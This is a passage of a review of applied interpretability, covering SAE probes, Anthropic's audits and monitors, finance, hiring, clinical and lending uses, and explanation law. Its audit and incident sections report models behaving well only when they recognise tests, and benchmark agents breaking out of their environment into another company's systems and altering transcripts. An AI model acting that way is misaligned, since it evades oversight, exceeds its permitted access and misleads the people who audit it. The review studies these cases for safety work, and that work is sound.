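1. A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message in pieces of up to 128 tokens, alongside the model that writes the reply.
2. An SAE with 32,768 features rewrites the second model's activations after layer 12.
3. A random forest, a kind of tree ensemble, uses the features active at each token to classify it as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

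Rakuten did not want to train the filter on its customers' personal data, so Goodfire trained it on synthetic messages written by a language model. The real messages varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data. The researchers cared most about recall, the share of the personal data that a method finds, and measured it on both synthetic and real messages. The SAE probe generalized considerably better to real messages than a probe on the raw activations. Probes that use attention to combine information from several tokens also did worse than the SAE probe. Goodfire shows the size of these gaps only in charts.

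The SAE probe had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% for the same Llama model when it was prompted to find the personal data. (F1 combines recall with the share of a method's detections that are correct.) This shows that the activations contain information that the prompt did not bring out. But only the probe had learned from labelled examples, so part of the difference is probably due to training.

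A better comparison is with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the task. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that a company can add new probes cheaply without disturbing existing ones.

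The SAE probe cost about a tenth as much as using GPT-5 Mini as a judge and a five-hundredth as much as using Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. Both judges are 2025 models, so the ratios have probably changed. The saving also comes from using a small model, so a probe without an SAE would save as much.

Rakuten's filter uses an SAE in production, but it does not explain any decision by Rakuten's agents. It uses Llama's activations to measure properties of the text. Goodfire reports that the features the probe relies on are very interpretable, but the article does not include those results. Interpretable features could help someone check that the probe is not relying on accidental patterns.

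### Audits and monitors at Anthropic

Anthropic's researchers examine the same model whose behaviour they want to understand. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. The researchers found a direction in activation space associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

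The 8% was measured on an altered model, so it does not estimate how often the released model misbehaves, but it still showed that the original result of 0% was misleading. For this, the researchers needed only a direction whose removal had a useful effect, not a circuit.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later trained two copies of the model they wanted to study, one to describe activations in text and the other to rebuild the activations from that description. Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it in writing.

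Such a pair could in principle share a private code, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being readable or faithful. They checked their audit findings with independent methods and also tested their own method on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. AI agents that used the descriptions investigated this model more successfully than agents with other tools. This result is stronger evidence than the plausibility of a description, because the researchers who trained the model already knew what the investigation should find.

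According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. More broadly, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

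A monitor has to flag the right cases without too many false alarms. Unlike an explanation, it doesn't have to show how the model produced its output, so the natural way to judge it is to count its errors on cases where the answer is known, as one would for a probe.

### Investigating incidents

Anthropic has also used interpretability to investigate incidents, including recent cybersecurity incidents and one during cyber testing by AISI. Lindsey explains that such investigations often depend on what was happening inside a model when it acted, or on which part of the context led to the action. Transcripts alone may not be enough to determine either.

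An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was investigated without this evidence. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the blogger James Henry (2026) found that neither OpenAI's report nor the one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. It could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

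OpenAI reported that its current system for monitoring written reasoning was not running at the time, and that it would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been. The incident therefore does not show that such monitoring failed. Henry also accepts that tools for reading activations may not yet be good enough for an episode with many agents and long chains of actions. The incident raises questions that internal evidence might help to answer, but there is no way to tell whether it would have answered them.

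### Two changes of direction

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking the networks into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. The team still does basic research, but more of that research now describes models at a higher level than individual parts.

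One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, methods that use only text will miss more, and companies will need to examine activations, probably before there is a complete theory of neural networks.

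Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in December 2025. Nanda and colleagues call the new approach pragmatic interpretability. They recommend trying the simplest method first and giving every project a proxy task, an objective test on which success would be evidence of progress towards the final goal. Their main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the researchers who did it had a definite problem and could see whether the method solved it.

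Their experience with SAEs in 2024 was a large part of the reason. The team had measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. They improved that score, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. They learned more from practical tests. They had expected probes on SAE features to work better than ordinary probes on new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model, though they remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

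Rakuten's filter is an exception to the result about probes: its SAE probe beat the ordinary one, which surprised the researchers who built it. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons: the difference between synthetic and real messages may have been larger than in earlier tests, the SAE had a smaller dictionary relative to the size of the activations, the filter classifies single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text is in Japanese. On synthetic English text alone, the SAE probe did not beat the ordinary one. The advantage may therefore be limited to certain conditions, but one deployment is too little evidence to identify them.

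Nanda and colleagues do not count pragmatic interpretability as mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense. They say near-complete reverse engineering is still far out of reach, though more time and investment might change this. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

Others want to continue towards full understanding. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that major scientific discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and a rule that work must prove useful within ten years might have stopped them. Another commenter replies that most progress in the world comes from small practical steps. Both claims are plausible as history, but neither is much evidence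 about whether large neural networks have mechanisms that people could describe in full.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a more specific objection. Proxy tasks compare interpretability methods with methods that need fewer resources and use only inputs and outputs. The essay argues that, over time, researchers will keep whichever methods win these comparisons, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. It gives text generated from activations as an example of a tool that may neither win the comparisons nor help people understand the model, because a reader can't trace a statement back to part of the activation and the text may describe something that isn't there.

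The objection is strongest when someone needs an explanation, not just a better result. Researchers can use a proxy task to show that subtracting a direction makes a test more informative, but not to show that they have correctly described what the direction represents. The older approach often had no such check either. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations, so the field has not chosen between them.

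### Lending and finance

In *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024) applied circuit methods to a compliance task. The researchers worked at Discover Financial Services, a US card company and lender. They prompted GPT-2 small to identify possible violations of fair-lending laws, which prohibit discrimination, and measured the logit difference between the right and wrong answers.

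They first used direct logit attribution, which calculates how much each head adds directly to that difference. Leaving out the rescaling step, head h contributes

o_h · (w_right − w_wrong)

to the logit difference, where o_h is the head's output and the two w vectors convert the stream into the logits of the two answers. They then used activation patching to test which heads mattered. Heads 10.2, 10.7 and 11.3 (the first number is the layer) supported the right answer, and heads 9.6 and 10.6 worked against it.

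These heads probably do not specialise in lending. Four of the five, all except 11.3, also belong to the name circuit that Wang and colleagues found in the same model. Two of them have opposite effects in the two tasks. In the name task, head 9.6 is a name mover, which promotes the right name, and head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which suppresses it. The heads more likely copy or suppress words in general, a behaviour that the lending prompts triggered. The experiment located parts of the model that affect the answer but did not establish a mechanism for judging whether a text breaks the law. Golgoon and colleagues present the work mainly as an introduction to what such methods might offer.

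Tatsat and Shater, two analysts at Barclays, cover more tasks in *Beyond the Black Box* (2025). They used attribution patching and the logit lens on GPT-2 models. The logit lens converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. The analysts also used SAEs on Google's Gemma models to look for features relevant to credit risk, bias, sentiment, trading and hallucination. They hope the techniques will help banks meet regulators' requirements, but describe mechanistic interpretability as "not yet widely adopted".

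The most detailed study in finance is about investment rather than lending. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) assigned 7,278 of the 131,072 features in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT to 46 economic topics. They then made the model more risk-averse in two ways, by instructing it in the prompt and by increasing the activation of a risk-aversion feature.

In one test, the model chose between two projects with the same risk but different expected value. Risk aversion should not affect this choice, because the more valuable project is better at any level of risk aversion. When steered with the feature, the model chose correctly at every strength tested. When prompted instead, it switched to the worse project once the instructions became strong enough. The researchers also found that the prompt changed many unrelated features. That alone would be weak evidence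 of side effects, since intervening on one SAE feature naturally leaves most others unchanged, but the wrong choice of project is independent evidence that the prompt had them.

Their other experiments used historical news. The model tended to classify company news too optimistically. Weakening a feature for positive sentiment raised a simulated trading strategy's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, from 4.24 to 4.51. The model also forecast that short-term US interest rates would rise during the 2008 financial crisis, when professional forecasters expected a fall. Strengthening a feature for quantitative easing, a way for central banks to support the economy, corrected the forecast. But the researchers already knew which direction was right, and someone making a real forecast would not know which feature to strengthen.

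None of these studies involves a language model that decides on loans, and none comes as close to a working financial system as Visa's transaction classifier.

### Interview decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job applicants. One of their two datasets was 111 real IT résumés whose names signalled different races and genders. With simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate was enough to keep bias very low. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

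With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, even though the prompts still warned against bias. The differences consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. They appeared in both open and commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications and did not reveal the bias.

The researchers then edited the activations of open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. The procedure at each layer is:

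1. Average the activations over synthetic texts about each of two groups, giving r₊ and r₋.
2. Take the difference between the averages, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Calculate the midpoint between the groups along this direction, b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. Replace every new activation v with v′ = v + (b − v · u)u.

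Suppose the groups average 3 and 1 along u, so that b is 2. Résumés at 2.8 and 0.9 would both move to 2, and later layers could no longer distinguish them along u. The rest of the activation stays the same. Setting the value to zero instead disrupted some models, such as Gemma-3, so much that they stopped giving valid answers.

Editing the directions for race and gender usually reduced the differences in interview rates to under 1%, and always to under 2.5%. MMLU scores fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral, and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%.

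A further experiment removed the names and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models showed bias here too, but changing the college can also change how prestigious an applicant looks, so the outputs alone do not show that race was the reason. The edit greatly reduced the bias, using a race direction learned from separate texts unrelated to these colleges. The models therefore probably inferred race from the college and used it, unless the direction also carries other information that correlates with race.

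Karvonen and Marks did not trace how the models turn this information into a decision, and their purpose did not require it. It is easy to check whether their edit worked by comparing interview rates. But the edit does not show why a model rejected a particular applicant, and they tested it only on altered résumés, not on real applicants. It also requires access to the model's activations, which an employer using a commercial model through an ordinary interface would not have.

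### Clinical language models

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) studied eleven open Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, using 8,617 hospital discharge notes from the research database MIMIC-IV. Professional coders had already assigned diagnosis codes to the notes, so the researchers did not need a language model to label the features. They grouped the main diagnoses into 17 broad categories, such as diseases of the circulatory system.

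For each category C they calculated a direction

v_C = W_dec (z̄_C − z̄_other),

where z̄_C is the average of the SAE features over notes in the category, z̄_other is the average over all other notes, and W_dec turns the difference back into activation space. They call these directions concept centers. The best single SAE feature for a category distinguished its notes from others with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A linear probe on the full activations usually reached 0.90 to 0.93.

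A feature could score well just by reacting to medical vocabulary or note length. The most useful check used notes from a neighbouring category, which are similar in vocabulary and length. Of the ten best features for a category, an average of only 0.3 to 0.6 were active on these notes. The features therefore seem to respond to the kind of illness, although they distinguish only broad groups of diseases.

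The researchers also added the directions to the models' activations. In a simulated clinical setting, the Qwen models then made 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. Clinicians who did not know how the answers were produced tended to prefer those with stronger concept activations, with 76% agreement where the difference in activation was largest. The researchers call the concept centers circuits, but these are directions that affect the output, and the experiments do not trace a path from the note to the diagnosis. The notes came from real patients, but the experiments were not part of anyone's care.

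*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) applies attribution methods to SAE features, with the aim of making attributions more consistent. The researchers fine-tuned the language model ModernBERT to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people in the ADNI research cohort. The model was right 72% of the time on ADNI and, without further training, 55% of the time on a second cohort, BrainLAT.

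They measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, where lower scores are better. For gradient times activation, a standard method, the score for Alzheimer's cases was 5.61 without the SAE and 5.63 with it, so the SAE alone did not help. The score fell to 1.62 only when they combined the SAE with a second network that merges six attribution methods. That network's training objective includes the same kind of stability score, so some improvement was to be expected. The model is right 55% of the time, so even a faithful explanation of it would be of little use to a doctor.

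## Which kind of explanation serves which purpose?

No single explanation of a lending model will suit everyone who might ask for one. A rejected applicant wants reasons, a developer wants to find a fault, an auditor has to check a claim, and a regulator has to judge the whole system.

| Who asks | Question | Access required | Cost | Available verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Which facts about me led to the rejection? | The lender runs the model; the applicant needs no access | Often a few hundred runs or gradient calculations | Rerunning the model with those facts changed |
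| Developer | What causes this fault, and what can I change to remove it? | Weights, activations, training data | Seconds for a rough circuit search; thousands of processor hours to train transcoders for a large model | Interventions on inputs and internal parts |
| Auditor | Is this claim about the model true? | Outputs for claims about behaviour; internals for claims about mechanism | Thousands of runs, or a specialist study | Output matching or interventions; formal proof for small networks |
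| Regulator | Is the system acceptable across all its decisions? | Decision records and the lender's own tests | Mostly staff time and data collection | Output matching on large samples, plus auditors' findings |

Developers have the most to gain from looking inside a model because they can edit what they find. Biloš and colleagues, for example, largely removed TabPFNv2's sensitivity to column order by editing one weight matrix. Attribution scores could have revealed this sensitivity but not which weights to edit. Other faults take less work to diagnose, and LIME was enough to show that one classifier recognised wolves by the snow.

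The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. An auditor can check whether an applicant's postcode affects the decision by changing the postcode and rerunning the model. To check whether the model infers race from the postcode and uses that inference, the auditor will usually need the model's activations, which many vendors do not provide.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give rejected applicants a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) sets out the main provisions. According to the official interpretations, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually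 considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the official example, in which a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB commentary sets no fixed number of reasons.

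In its 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give accurate reasons. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. Two years earlier, the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models* had stressed that the rules were flexible enough to accommodate AI.

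The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular among the documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". The duty to give reasons remains, because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

In *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) reports that the agency restated the duty in a new circular, 2026-03, in May 2026. That report is unconfirmed, and its description of the new circular closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03.

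Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. One ends liability under the regulation for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than another. Differences in approval rates may therefore matter less in ECOA cases, and evidence about whether a model uses a protected characteristic may matter more.

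In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had failed to give a customer this information. The court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to do in practice. The Court of Justice answered in case C-203/22 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied.

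The ruling of 27 February 2025 also requires the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, adds in its summary that the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the decision used. The Court held that giving people a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling them how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate.

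Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that significantly affects them is based on certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

### Would an attribution or a circuit be enough?

Attribution methods produce roughly what a US notice requires, a short list of factors. The list's accuracy depends on the reference point. In the lending example, both networks reject an applicant with a steady income and high debt, (1, 0). If the reference point is an approved applicant, (1, 1), the Shapley values are 0 for income and −1 for debt, so the notice would correctly give debt as the reason. If the reference point is an applicant with no steady income and high debt, (0, 0), both values are 0 and the lender has no reason to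 put in the notice.

Even an accurate list of factors can mislead someone who wants to know what to do next. For an applicant with neither advantage, the comparison with (1, 1) gives −0.5 for each factor. A notice that names both is correct, but the applicant might think that paying off debt alone would get them halfway to approval. It would change nothing, because both networks still output 0 for (0, 1). The lender can rerun the model to find this out, then tell the applicant that both factors have to change.

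A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the prediction. It suits one purpose of the US notice, which is to help people improve their credit status, and is close to the EU Court's suggestion about different data. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful and still useless if the change it gives is to a person's age.

SHAP creates a more serious legal problem when it attributes part of the output to a column the network ignores, which can happen when two columns are correlated. A notice that named this column would be wrong, because the reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored. Lenders can guard against this by varying the column alone and checking whether the output changes.

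A lender does not need a circuit to write a US notice, and a circuit alone is not enough. "Hidden unit v cancelled the approval" does not name a fact about the applicant. Tracing v back to the inputs gives the reason "high debt", but Shapley values with a suitable reference point gave the same reason. Networks A and B would lead to the same notice although they work differently, and the law allows this because lenders need not explain how a factor affected the decision.

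The EU ruling seems closer to requiring a mechanistic explanation, since it refers to the procedure "actually applied". But a diagram with a thousand edges is even harder for most customers to understand than a formula. A short summary of the circuit might qualify if someone had checked the summary as well as the circuit. A list of attribution scores alone shows which data mattered but little about the procedure, so it would probably need what-if results alongside it. For Article 86, either kind of explanation could help with the main elements of a decision, but neither covers the system's role in the wider procedure, such as whether an employee reviewed its output.

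### Models that are interpretable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for avoiding the problem by using interpretable models wherever feasible. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, define these as models whose decision logic is explicit by design and simple enough for a person to follow. An explanation that sometimes disagrees with the black box will give some applicants the wrong reasons, and if it always agreed, the lender could use it to make the decisions instead.

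A common example is the generalised additive model with pairs, which a survey of interpretable designs by Gao and colleagues gives as

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each function f takes only one or two input features, so a person can plot it and see what it does. The single pair term x1 · x2 reproduces the lender's rule on the four binary inputs. If the lender used that formula to decide, nobody would need to test whether the explanation was faithful, but checking whether a column such as postcode was a proxy for race would still require data about the applicants.

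The usual objection is that such models predict less well. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert tried to reduce this cost for tables with a network that makes its decisions from SAE features. As Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, describe it, they build the network in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary MLP on the table.
2. Train an SAE on the MLP's last hidden layer.
3. Retrain the final layer to predict from the SAE's reconstruction.
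4. Merge the SAE's decoder and the final layer, both of which are linear, into one matrix.

If f is the vector of SAE features, Mᵀ the decoder and W the final layer, the class scores are

W(Mᵀf) = (WMᵀ)f.

Each feature adds its activation times a fixed weight to the score. The decision uses only the SAE features, so there is no reconstruction error for the explanation to leave out. A separate program labels each feature by looking for a short rule that describes the training examples on which the feature is most active.

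The table compares XNNTab with two simple models and with XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble. The scores are macro F1, which is F1 averaged over the classes.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost | Active features per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 | 28.7 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 33 |
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 19 |
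| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 3.3 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 115 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 | 32 |
| Cars | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 27 |

XNNTab scored below XGBoost on six of the seven datasets, usually by 0.02 or less, and matched or beat the ordinary MLP on all but one. On the credit data, logistic regression matched XNNTab and scored only 0.015 below XGBoost. This supports Rudin's position for small credit tables, although the dataset has only 1,000 applicants. The study did not compare XNNTab with tabular foundation models such as TabPFN.

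XNNTab's explanations are more complex than its final formula. A credit decision uses 19 features on average, and each rule has about three conditions, so a full explanation has more than 50 conditions. The rules also describe the features only approximately. On the income data, one rule describes unmarried people aged 22 or under who work at most 32 hours a week, but it covers only 38% of the training examples that strongly activate its feature. A person can therefore activate the feature without fitting the rule, and a notice based on the rule would be wrong for that person. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and incomplete, and that some features have no rule.

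Even approximate rules can reveal a problem. In the selection of features that Elhadri and colleagues published for the income data, the six with the most strongly activating examples all have rules that include "not married". ECOA bans discrimination by marital status, so a US lender that found such rules in a credit model would have to act. SHAP could also show that the model uses marital status, but the rules show which other facts the model combines it with.

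### An interpretable language model

Moshkovitz and colleagues say that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable-by-design version. A survey by Gao and colleagues found that researchers had tested most candidates only at small or moderate scale. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers also need far more computation than ordinary transformers.

The company Guide Labs has since trained a larger model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built a list of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. They then placed a concept module between the transformer and the layer that produces the logits. Each logit is an exact sum of contributions, so a developer can see how much each concept added and can strengthen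 or suppress that concept. Developers can also trace an output to input tokens and to similar training data.

Madsen and colleagues measured the concept module's effect on efficiency by training models with and without it, across a roughly thousandfold range of compute. The module caused a small loss of efficiency that did not grow with scale, while the models' measured interpretability improved. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Because those models used more compute, the gap cannot be attributed to interpretability alone.

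These results weaken the argument that the trade-offs of interpretability must grow with model size. They don't show that such a model could match the best systems, because the comparison was with open models of about the same size. The exact sum explains only the last step. The concept module has about 4% of the parameters, and the transformer that detects the concepts is still an ordinary network. If it wrongly detects a concept, the sum will accurately show that concept's contribution but not why the transformer detected it. Finding the cause would still require patching or a similar method.

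Gao and colleagues count a model as intrinsically interpretable if its interpretable parts lie on the path that produces the output, so that changing them changes the output directly. Steerling-8B and XNNTab meet this definition. The interpretable parts of such a model can still be mislabeled or receive their input from an opaque computation.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Researchers seldom test which kind of explanation serves which purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the model's labels matched the researchers' in 88% of 25 spot checks. User studies are more common at conferences on human–computer interaction, which the survey did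 not cover.

Practitioners are more positive than this evidence justifies. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 44.1% said that explanations had helped significantly and 32.4% found them moderately helpful, but only 11.8% had run a user study. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer the survey. Of the respondents, 44.1% had difficulty explaining the results to end users, and 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their work.

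An experiment could compare the two approaches directly by giving some people a circuit and others attribution scores for the same model, then counting how often each group made the right decision. The study of intensive-care models by Yeo and colleagues came close, but its clinicians rated explanations based on SAE features and on integrated gradients rather than making decisions with them. Hong and Roth tested people's predictions, but with explanations that the model had written. Neither study shows whether circuits would help bank or hospital staff make better decisions than attributions would.

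Users' ratings are a poor way to judge whether an explanation helps them because, as Hong and Roth found, an explanation can raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. A useful trial would therefore include cases where the model is wrong and record how often people notice. It would also need one group that sees only the prediction and another that can change the inputs and rerun the model, since many users may need no explanation beyond what they learn by doing so.
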